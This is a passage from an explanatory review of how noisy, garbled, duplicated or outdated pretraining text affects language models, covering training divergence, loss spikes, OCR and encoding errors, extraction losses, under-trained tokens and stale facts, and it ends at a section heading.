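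Zhang and colleagues found that the position of the noise also mattered. Inserting noise between tokens caused more divergences than overwriting tokens, even though insertion preserved the whole passage. At 55% noise, overwriting leaves about 40 tokens of a 90-token passage, while insertion keeps all 90 and adds 110 noise tokens.

### Deeper models are more vulnerable

Larger models diverged more often at the same share of noise. Zhang and colleagues varied width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and depth (the number of layers) separately. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had little effect, but adding layers had a large effect. The deepest model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in 15% of runs at only 5% noise.

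That figure is three runs out of 20. If noise had no effect, three divergences among 20 noisy and 20 clean runs would all fall in the noisy group about 12% of the time, so the result alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing as part of a trend, since divergence became more common with both depth and the share of noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. These models diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, even though one might expect a subnetwork that receives mostly noise to become unstable and destabilize the rest.

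### Predicting noise from noise

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (May 2026), Guo, Peng and colleagues examined how language models process random tokens internally. Models use a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token's influence on the current prediction. For every noise token, Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to earlier noise tokens. In models of 160 million parameters trained with 30% noise, this share grew during training. They call this "noise self-modeling" and suggest that it makes models more vulnerable.

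A short warm-up before pretraining reduced attention from noise tokens to other noise tokens. In the warm-up, a model learned to predict sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters. These sequences look random but contain long-range patterns. Attention between noise tokens was at first higher in the warmed-up models than in models without a warm-up, but it was lower within 2,000 steps of pretraining. The reduction was concentrated in the last four layers. After a warm-up of 65 million tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained with 15% noise needed 49% less ordinary training to reach the same loss.

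The link between this attention pattern and the harm from noise is still a hypothesis. The warm-up's largest gain was at 50% noise, where it lowered the 160M model's loss by 0.052, but it also lowered the loss by 0.026 on clean text, so about half of that gain had nothing to do with noise. Attending to earlier noise may be useful, because a model has to detect noise before it can treat it separately.

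Noise did more damage in these experiments than in those of Ru and colleagues. Without a warm-up, the one-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 114 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity rose to 130 with 5% noise and to 160 with 15%. These models were trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, and the noise replaced some of their ordinary text, which is a serious loss in such a short run.

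### Telling noise from a high learning rate

When a run diverges, developers need to know whether to clean the data or reduce the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that attention scores can help. For the current token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, **q**, and for each earlier token a list called a key, **k**. Their match is the attention logit:

*z* = (**q** · **k**) / √*d*

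where *d* is the length of each list. The model then converts the logits into weights that add up to 1. If one logit is far larger than the others, almost all the weight goes to a single token, which makes training unstable.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest logit at step 1,000, when the earliest runs diverged. On clean text with a high learning rate, runs began to diverge in settings where the largest logit exceeded about 4,000. On noisy text with a lower learning rate, the threshold was about 1,800. The largest logit never reached 4,000 on noisy text, even at 70% noise, where every run diverged. A diverged run with a largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000 therefore probably has a data problem. The same thresholds held for other model sizes and for a mixture-of-experts model.

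The exact numbers probably depend on the training setup. Earlier research on high learning rates put the threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of longer runs. Developers could use the method on their own models but would need to find their own thresholds.

### How far this applies to large training runs

Several features of the experiments made divergence more likely than in a typical run. Most of the noise shares were extreme, and the 540M model never diverged at 30% noise. The peak learning rate of 0.0185 was already fairly close to the unstable range. On clean text, the share of the 540M model's runs that diverged rose from about none to about all as the rate increased from 0.0325 to 0.0525. The models also lacked query-key normalisation, a common technique that keeps the logits small by rescaling queries and keys before the model compares them. Adding it prevented every divergence,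 even at 70% noise.

Query-key normalisation does not make noise harmless. In runs that stayed stable without it, more noise still meant a higher loss on ordinary tokens, and Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible. The short runs may also understate the risk, because a run on trillions of tokens has many more chances to diverge.

Pipelines like FineWeb's remove the easiest cases. A page of pure gibberish would fail the rule that requires at least two common English words. A changelog with ordinary sentences between its identifiers could pass, and it resembles the inserted noise that caused the most divergences. None of these studies measured how much such noise remains after filtering.

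### Repeated tokens and loss spikes

Developers of large models have traced instability to repetition more often than to randomness. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI investigated frequent loss spikes in an earlier OLMo model and found many documents with long runs of repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens) in the batches where spikes occurred.

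For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times, a filter that *OLMoE* (2024) also describes for an earlier model. They also programmed the trainer to ignore the loss on any such sequences that remained. In a comparison of two runs, this eliminated many but not all spikes in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), which often came before spikes in the loss.

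Walsh and colleagues caution that the same sequence does not always cause a spike. It can cause one in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after reshuffling. It can also appear elsewhere in the same run without a spike. Other causes also mattered. In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, a new way of initializing the model's parameters reduced the share of extreme gradient values from 0.40% to 0.03%.

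*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, likewise attributes spikes to interactions between the data and the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing. When Ling's developers detected a spike, they skipped the update and mixed the same data into later batches. If the spike persisted, they lowered the learning rate. This procedure improved benchmark results, which suggests that much of the data did no harm later in training.

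The OLMo filter occasionally catches text that a developer might want. Banaei and colleagues found that the filter had blocked parts of 18 documents inserted in their experiment with OLMo 2 1B. Two of these, each inserted only once, had no effect on training because the filter blocked their entire text. The filter would not catch Zhang and colleagues' noise, because five tokens in random order almost never form the same sequence 32 times in a row.

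### Spikes and dips in Mellum 2

The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, May 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The model has 12 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, and was trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. Two loss spikes at the very start of training came from stretches of data with very few different tokens, including sequences that repeated a single token 8,192 times. The developers then removed every 8,192-token sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens.

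Mellum 2 uses query-key normalisation, so the technique did not prevent these spikes. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who tested the technique against lasting divergence and did not count brief spikes. The 82-token rule would catch a sequence made only of five random tokens, but not the same noise scattered through an ordinary document.

Another fault in Mellum 2's data made the loss fall instead of rise. Some long documents were so repetitive that cutting them into sequences of 8,192 tokens produced several identical sequences. The data pipeline sorted sequences by a hash, a number computed from their tokens, which placed identical sequences next to each other and at about the same position in each of the 16 equal parts of a training phase. The loss therefore dipped 16 times per phase, or roughly once every 390 billion tokens in the first phase. Kojic and colleagues found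 no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in place, because removing them from the prepared data would have been difficult.

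## Damaged text and barely trained tokens

A faulty program usually damages text in a regular pattern, unlike random noise, so a model can learn the damage as it would learn a spelling. The harm depends largely on how much text the program damaged, which can range from a single phrase to most of the online text in a language.

### A phrase from two columns

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that had appeared in about two dozen scientific papers by early 2025. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (February 2025) describes how readers found it. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer, then searched for it and found more papers, most with authors from Iran. He suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in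 two columns. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that reads straight across the page joins them.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to scanning errors of this kind in two papers from the 1950s. They also found a possible second origin in Farsi, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, so a translator could confuse them when writing about scanning electron microscopy, a common technique. Papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts before GPT-3 existed, so GPT-3 cannot have been their source. A translation error would also fit a later correction by the publisher MDPI, which changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". The two errors may have happened independently.

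To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, still made the error.

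Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. GPT-3's training data included Common Crawl, whereas GPT-2's came from pages linked on Reddit and BERT's from books and Wikipedia. But GPT-3 also has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models can recall a text after seeing fewer copies of it. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the new data from that of model size.

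The completions are good evidence that the later models learned the phrase from some text. They do not show how often a model would use it when someone asks about microscopes, because the prompts came from the papers with the scanning error. Proving that Common Crawl was the source would require retraining a model without the phrase, which outsiders cannot do. Developers could filter out the phrase, but the filter would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

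### Burmese text in two encodings

Unicode, the international standard for text, gives every character a number called a code point. Zawgyi, a Burmese font from 2007, uses the same range of code points but gives many of them different meanings. Text typed in Zawgyi therefore looks right only in a Zawgyi font. Carr, Hoffman and Swartz (2018) reported in *Fixing Burmese* that 78.7% of Burmese queries to Google Search in mid-2017 were clearly in Zawgyi and only 0.9% clearly in Unicode. Myanmar officially switched to Unicode in October 2019, but many older pages remain online.

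The conversion rules published by the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, show that several common signs are off by one position:

| Code point | Meaning in Zawgyi | Meaning in Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| U+1039 | Asat: no vowel follows this consonant | Virama: stack the next consonant underneath |
| U+103A | Y sign | Asat |
| U+103B | R sign | Y sign |
| U+103C | W sign | R sign |
| U+103D | H sign | W sign |

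The first syllable of "Myanmar" is written as an m with an r sign around it, followed by an n with an asat. Unicode encodes this as U+1019 (m), U+103C (r), U+1014 (n) and U+103A (asat). Zawgyi encodes it as U+103B (r), U+1019 (m), U+1014 (n) and U+1039 (asat), with the r sign stored before the m. A program that reads the Zawgyi version as Unicode gets a y sign with no letter before it, then m, then n, then a code that stacks the next consonant under the n. A file stores U+103B as the same three bytes, E1 80 BB, whether it means the r sign or the y sign.

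Software therefore has to guess the encoding from the order of the characters. Google's detector looks at each pair of neighbouring code points and compares how likely the second is to follow the first in each kind of text:

score = Σ ln [*p*(next code point | current one, in Unicode text) / *p*(next code point | current one, in Zawgyi text)]

A strongly negative score indicates Zawgyi. A few characters can be enough to identify it. In the documentation for Google's *Tools for processing font encodings used in Myanmar*, the detector gives a string of three code points a 99.98% probability of being Zawgyi. Read as Unicode, the string contains an instruction to stack a consonant but no consonant to stack. However, the Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar Encoding in Unicode* notes that some strings are valid in both encodings, so no detector can always be right. Google's earlier detector used handwritten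 rules that mistook documents in Mon and Shan, two other languages of Myanmar, for Zawgyi, and the conversion to Unicode garbled them.

Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, found Zawgyi-encoded text when they checked a multilingual corpus from Common Crawl by hand. The first two authors split 498 languages between them and looked at 20 documents in each. They could not read most of the languages, so they looked for obvious faults, such as text in the wrong language or badly displayed characters. They dropped 79 languages, leaving 419. In 141 languages, a significant amount of the text came from the Bible, which is accurate but a narrow sample of a language.

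Eight languages had significant problems with viramas, which many South and Southeast Asian scripts use to join or silence letters. Stray spaces had separated the viramas from their letters, and Kudugunta and colleagues removed them in 40 languages. Burmese and Mon still looked wrong because much of the text was encoded in Zawgyi rather than standard Unicode. Kudugunta and colleagues converted every document to which a detector gave a more than 50% probability of being Zawgyi.

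Other developers of Burmese systems describe the same mixture. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports both encodings in text from five Common Crawl snapshots, and the developers converted this text to Unicode. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which covers a test of reasoning in Burmese, warns that raw web corpora may still contain text in other encodings.

These projects repaired the text but did not measure how much the mixture harms a language model. Harm is plausible because the mixture splits an already small supply of text. A model that learns a word from Unicode pages has to learn it again from Zawgyi pages, where some of the same code points represent different characters. Zawgyi also allows several spellings of what looks like the same word, since a vowel may come before or after its consonant. According to Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* (2019),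 this made it hard to train classifiers to detect hate speech, and the company began converting posts to Unicode before classifying them.

An unusual encoding may do little harm if a corpus uses it consistently. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) compared 16 ways of turning characters into the units that a model reads, in 38 combinations of language and encoding. The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each was trained on roughly six billion characters of Chinese, Korean, Georgian or Tamil. For Georgian and Tamil, all the encodings performed similarly, even though some produced sequences seven or eight times as long as others. For Chinese and Korean, shorter encodings gave significantly better results, perhaps because each character in those languages carries more information.

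Each of these models used one encoding throughout for its main script. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Zawgyi causes problems for a model mainly when it is mixed with Unicode, but Jang and colleagues did not test a mixed corpus.

### What page extraction loses

Programs that extract text from web pages also make systematic mistakes. Suppose the invented publisher puts its staff list online. One extractor may delete the table, another may keep the names but lose some department numbers, and a third may run two columns together. Each extractor repeats its mistake on every page with a similar layout, so the corpus can lose most of its usable examples of tables.

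FineWeb's developers used the extractor trafilatura. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DataComp-LM, another open project on training data, found little difference between extractors on standard benchmarks. They chose resiliparse because it is fast. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC uses a third program, jusText, which left more text after filtering.

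Li and colleagues ran all three programs on the same web pages and then applied DataComp-LM's filters. Over three runs each, one-billion-parameter models averaged 28.3 on a collection of general benchmarks when trained on resiliparse's text and 28.6 when trained on trafilatura's. The standard deviations were 0.7 and 1.0, so the difference could easily be chance. To test tables and code, they selected pages that probably contained them before extracting any text, then trained seven-billion-parameter models on mixtures that included these pages.

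| Test | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText | Without the selected pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | 42.6 | 41.9 | 41.2 | Does not apply |
| Questions about tables (WikiTableQuestions) | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Writing code, pages added in the last stage of training | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Writing code, pages included from the start | 18.1 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 18.9 |

The code scores are averages over five programming languages on versions of HumanEval, a benchmark in which models complete short programs. In the table test, the selected pages made up 20% of the training mixture, and the model without them had twice as much training.

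The differences on tables are large. JusText selects ordinary sentences and usually removes whole tables. Trafilatura rewrites tables with separator marks but sometimes loses cell contents, while resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes merges columns. Resiliparse also did best when the test tables used formats it never produces, so its advantage was not just familiarity with one layout. Li and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as differences in the text around the tables, and they did not have the resources to repeat the 7B runs.

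Damaged tables can go unnoticed if developers check only general benchmarks. DataComp-LM's 7B model and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored similarly on general benchmarks, at 56.0 and 56.5, but on questions about tables DataComp-LM's model scored 5.0 and Llama scored 29.3. Li and colleagues repeated the last stage of the DataComp-LM model's training with a data mix that included 20% table pages extracted with resiliparse. This raised the table score to 22.7 and lowered the general score to 53.7. When they averaged the new model's parameters with the old one's, giving the new model a weight of 85%, the result scored 22.4 on tables and 55.7 on general benchmarks.

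The results for code are less clear. Trafilatura often removes line breaks and indentation, which matter in Python, yet models trained on its output did about as well as those trained on resiliparse's, possibly because a quarter of the mixture was properly formatted source code. JusText tends to drop code blocks, and models trained with its version of the code pages added did worse than models trained without any such pages.

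How faithfully an extractor preserves a page is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will learn from the extracted text. *AICC* (2025) introduces MinerU-HTML, an extractor that uses a language model, and scores extractors from 0 to 1 on how closely the code they extract resembles the original. MinerU-HTML scored 0.91 and trafilatura 0.13. Resiliparse scored 0.06, partly because it loses the marks that show where code begins and ends. Li and colleagues found no clear disadvantage to using resiliparse instead of trafilatura, despite its lower score for code.

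*MegaMath* (2025) reports that trafilatura discarded the HTML elements containing mathematical formulas. The corpus's developers rewrote those elements so that trafilatura would keep them, then continued training models on up to 15 billion tokens of each version of the text. The repaired text clearly improved results on mathematical problems that the models solved step by step. With the same repair, resiliparse kept more irrelevant text and produced worse data than trafilatura, the reverse of the result for tables.

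Better extraction may also improve general ability. *Dripper* (2025) compares two corpora of about 63 billion tokens each, one extracted by trafilatura and the other by a small language model that picks out a page's main content. Models trained on the second corpus scored higher on tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension. Models trained on text from the three older programs scored about equally on general benchmarks, so those programs may share weaknesses that don't show up when they are compared only with each other.

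The choice of extractor also affects which pages remain after filtering. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, only 39% of the pages that passed the filter did so with more than one extractor. Combining the pages from all three extractors, with somewhat looser filters for two of them, increased the corpus for the largest run from 386 billion to 662 billion tokens. General scores hardly changed (47.4 and 47.6). A filter can therefore reject a good page because the extractor damaged it, and reading the remaining pages would not reveal the loss.

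### Tokens with almost no training text

The vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-2 contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space before it, as a single token. GPT-J, a model from another developer, uses the same vocabulary but gives this token a probability of less than 1% even when a prompt calls for repeating it. Researchers call such tokens under-trained, or "glitch tokens". They arise as follows:

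1. Developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. If a username is common enough in the sample, it eventually becomes one token.
2. The developers give each token a number and create a table with one row per number. The row is the token's embedding, a list of values that represents the token inside the model. At first these values are random.
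3. They train the model on a different corpus in which the username hardly ever occurs. Each training step uses the text to adjust the input embeddings of the tokens in that text, so the username's row receives almost no adjustments.
4. Weight decay may meanwhile shrink the unused row towards zero. With a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ, its length after *n* steps is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times the original. For η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, that is about 5%.
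5. When a user types the username, the tokenizer converts it to its number and the model looks up the row. The rest of the model then has to work with values that it never learned to interpret.

This resembles the broken reference to department 70 in the publisher's staff list, which a referential rule would reject. The model has no such rule, and its table does contain a row for the token, so it uses whatever values that row holds.

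In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find barely trained tokens without access to the training text. They first convert each token to text and back. If the result is a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original, so they list it separately. They then look for unusual embeddings. In many models, an input embedding close to zero indicates that the token was rare in training.

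Some models use the same table for input and output, so they need another test. At every training step, the model also learns to give a low probability to tokens that are not the next one. Tokens that are never the right answer all receive similar adjustments, and their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector **u**, and calculate its distance from each token's embedding **e**:

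distance = 1 − (**e** · **u**) / (‖**e**‖ ‖**u**‖)

A small distance marks the token as suspicious. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%. For OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data are public, the embeddings closely matched how often each token had occurred. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175.

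The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on where the vocabulary came from:

| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Made from the model's own training corpus | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 (7 billion) | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
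| Llama 3 (70 billion) | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 462 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat (72 billion) | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 2,047 of 2,968 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo was trained on different text and has about 18 times as many under-trained tokens. The models also differ in size and training settings, so this is not a controlled comparison. Across the models in the study, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

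Some of these tokens come from damaged text in the sample used to build the tokenizer. The vocabulary of Yi 9B includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled "\n", the code for a new line. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several long tokens that come from one document of run-together placeholder text. A faulty document can therefore permanently take up space in the vocabulary, even if the training corpus doesn't include it.

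OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also mishandled many of the suspicious tokens in their vocabulary. They replaced a token with invented text and then could not tell the two apart, or began repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with new problem tokens, some of which seem to come from Chinese advertisements. One token appeared to make GPT-4o end its answer. Several tokens caused problems in Anthropic's Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which apparently uses a different tokenizer. The newest models that Land and Bartolo tested are from 2024, so their counts may not apply to current models.

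Under-trained tokens waste part of the vocabulary, and attackers may be able to use them to get around a model's safeguards. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text the same way for the tokenizer, training and users' prompts, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

### How far the damage spreads

The nonsense microscopy phrase and SolidGoldMagikarp affect specific outputs and are too rare to change an average score noticeably. Their effects can still be obvious to anyone who enters the right words, and can occur in very large models.

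Damage affects a whole subject when a program makes the same mistake on most of its pages. Lost tables and formulas are the best-supported examples, because researchers have trained models on differently extracted versions of the same pages. Zawgyi text could similarly weaken a model's Burmese, but the evidence comes from search engines and classifiers, not from a controlled pretraining experiment.

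Several other kinds of consistent damage, such as the garbled name "RenÃ©", have no measured effect on a large language model. UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, stores "é" as two bytes, C3 and A9. A program that reads them as Latin-1, an older encoding, treats each byte as a separate character and displays "Ã©". The pipelines in FineWeb2 and *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) both repair such faults with FTFY. A model could presumably also learn "RenÃ©" as a rare second spelling of the name, with little effect on anything else.

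Even correctly decoded text can contain the same character in two forms. Unicode can store "é" as one code point or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but can produce different tokens. Unicode normalisation converts them to one form. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024), normalising the training and test data for a Hindi grammar parser raised its score from 87.09 to 87.38. The gain is small, and the parser is much simpler than a language model.

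Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, also allows different sequences of code points for text that looks the same. *PrahokBART* (2025), a paper on a model that generates Khmer text, tested how much normalisation helped a simple statistical model predict the next character. It concluded that ambiguous encodings were relatively rare in its corpora, though they could still cause trouble in a user's prompt.

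## Outdated versions of facts

When Amara Osei was promoted from sales assistant to sales manager, a clerk at the invented publisher could correct the staff list by typing the new title over the old one. On the web, pages with the old title stay online, other sites may have copied them, and pages with the new title appear only gradually. A corpus from the months after the promotion will contain both titles, and the old one will probably be more common.

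Training pushes a model to match these proportions. Suppose the words "Amara Osei is the publisher's" occur 40 times in a corpus, followed 30 times by the old title and 10 times by the new one. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the old title, its loss on these sentences is lowest when

*p* = 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75

A program that always picks the most probable answer would then give the old title every time, even though a quarter of the pages are up to date. If each page began with its date, the model could learn a different answer for each period.

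### The effective cutoff

Developers often state a model's cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source can be years older than the stated cutoff. They defined the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best.

One study measured a model's effective cutoff using 5,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, with one version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. The researchers computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values for each month, and averaged the rest. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average. Perplexity tends to be low on text that a model has seen often, so the monthly averages indicate which versions were common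 in the training data, even if the developer keeps those data private.

For models trained on the Pile, the method gave the expected date. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times, and perplexity dropped sharply for versions from that month. The RedPajama training data included a copy from March 2023, but the models fitted versions from mid-2019 best. Within each model family, the effective cutoff varied little with size, both for Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and for Llama models of 7 to 65 billion.

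### Why the old versions win

Cheng and colleagues then searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for copies of the 5,000 pages. They counted a document as a copy if it differed from some version of a page by less than 20% of its characters, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched most closely. Over 80% of the copies in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023, even though the data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from that year.

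One cause is that new crawls contain old pages. A crawler collects whatever is online, including other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles that nobody has updated for years, so a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains versions from as far back as 2016. Falcon-RW, a model trained only on web pages, fitted the January 2020 version of Wikipedia best even though its training data excluded wikipedia.org, because it had learned the articles from copies on other sites.

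The other cause is that deduplication misses edited copies. C4 contained two copies of one article that differed only in spacing and line breaks, and other copies that differed only in citation numbers. Each surviving copy gives its version more weight in training, while the newest version usually appears once.

The closest thing to a controlled test is a comparison of two sets of Pythia models. One set was trained on the ordinary Pile and the other on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the deliberate extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia but still contained older versions from web crawls. In the second set, the sharp minimum in perplexity disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, so changing the number of copies changed which version the models fitted. For RedPajama, the evidence is only that the most common versions and the lowest perplexity fall at about the same date.

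### How well newer models fit recent text

The gap has not closed in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five models with training data up to December 2023. The best-fitting versions of Wikipedia dated from 2018 to 2020. Across 13 models, including eight from the original study, the effective cutoff differed from the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years.

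They also tested verb tense. A model should assign high probability to "was" after "In 1960 there" and to "will" after a future year. The first year in which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones marks the model's boundary between past and future. That year was off by only 0.85 years on average.

| Model | End of training data | Best-fitting Wikipedia | Boundary year from verb tense |
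|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | Early 2020 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

A model with an effective cutoff of 2018 can still contain information about later years. The perplexity test measures how well a model predicts the wording of particular pages, and a model can predict the 2018 wording best even if it learned about later events from other text.

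Developers of commercial models usually withhold the probabilities that this test requires. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to find dates after which a model's answers became markedly worse. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B worsened after September 2023, although its stated cutoff was ten months later. Claude Sonnet 4's answers worsened twice, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double declines reflect separate phases of training. However, models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot also had a first decline in the last week of February 2023. Four developers are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same fortnight, so the questions themselves or a change in the public web may be responsible.

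### When a model can produce the newer answer

A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the newer fact, or because it learned both and gives the older one a higher probability. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The offices were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

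They asked each question without a date ("Who is the head coach of …?") and with a date from the newer holder's term ("As of 2021, who was …?"). A record counts as a conflict if

*P*(older answer | undated question) > *P*(newer answer | undated question)

*P*(newer answer | dated question) ≫ *P*(older answer | dated question)

To exclude facts that a model had not learned, a record was kept only if the model assigned the newer answer an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, or a typical probability of about 5% per token. The smallest model met this threshold on 28% of the records and the largest on 66%.

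In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining records, the model defaulted to the older answer. Putting a date such as "In 2021:" before the undated question recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Asking for the most up-to-date fact without giving a date recovered the newer answer in only 15% to 42%.

| Model | Conflicts, as a share of records kept | Recovered by a date | Recovered by patching | Recovered by the date direction | Recovered by a random direction |
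|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The high recovery rates partly result from the definition, since a record counts as a conflict only if a dated question produces the newer answer. Conflicts also make up just 2% to 13%, roughly, of the cases in which a model gave the older holder a higher probability. Each model did so in about 53% or 54% of all 8,746 records, but only 101 of these cases met the definition in the smallest model and 596 in the largest. In the rest, the model either had not learned the newer name well enough or did not clearly switch to it when given a date.

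The last three columns of the table come from experiments on the models' internal calculations. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. In activation patching, Hossain and colleagues ran the dated question and saved the list for its last token at one layer. They then ran the undated question, replaced the list at the same place with the saved one, and checked whether the model switched to the newer answer. At the most effective layer, the model switched in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

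This confirms that a date changes the answer through a signal in identifiable layers. However, the most effective layers were all in the last quarter of the stack, and in Llama 3.1 8B the most effective was the last layer. By then the model has nearly finished computing its next token, so replacing the list is close to copying the answer.

A separate test added the average change that a date causes to the numbers for an undated question. In the two Qwen models, this worked much better than a random change of the same size, but it worked only slightly better in Mistral and Llama.

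Hossain and colleagues propose that these conflicts occur because the older name appears more often in the training text. They did not test this directly, which would have required counting both names in the training data or changing their frequency and retraining. They caution that their percentages do not estimate how often users get outdated answers, because the records cover only offices whose holder changed.

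### Stale recall and invention

When a language model gives a wrong name, the name may be outdated or invented. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separated these two errors using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts and six instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named a former coach, Thomas Tuchel, which is stale recall. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that is not on the club's recorded list of coaches, which counts as invention.

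The two kinds of answer look equally confident, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) A similar classifier detected whether a fact had changed since the model's training, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. Existing methods for detecting uncertainty or falsehood scored only 0.49 to 0.57 on that task.

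Hossain and colleagues were much less successful at detecting conflicts from internal numbers, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. The two results are compatible because Hossain and colleagues looked for cases in which a model had learned both answers, while Elbadry and colleagues looked for facts that had changed after the model's training data ended. Cleaning the corpus could not prevent the second kind of error, because the newer fact did not yet exist.

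### Whether fine-tuning repairs old data

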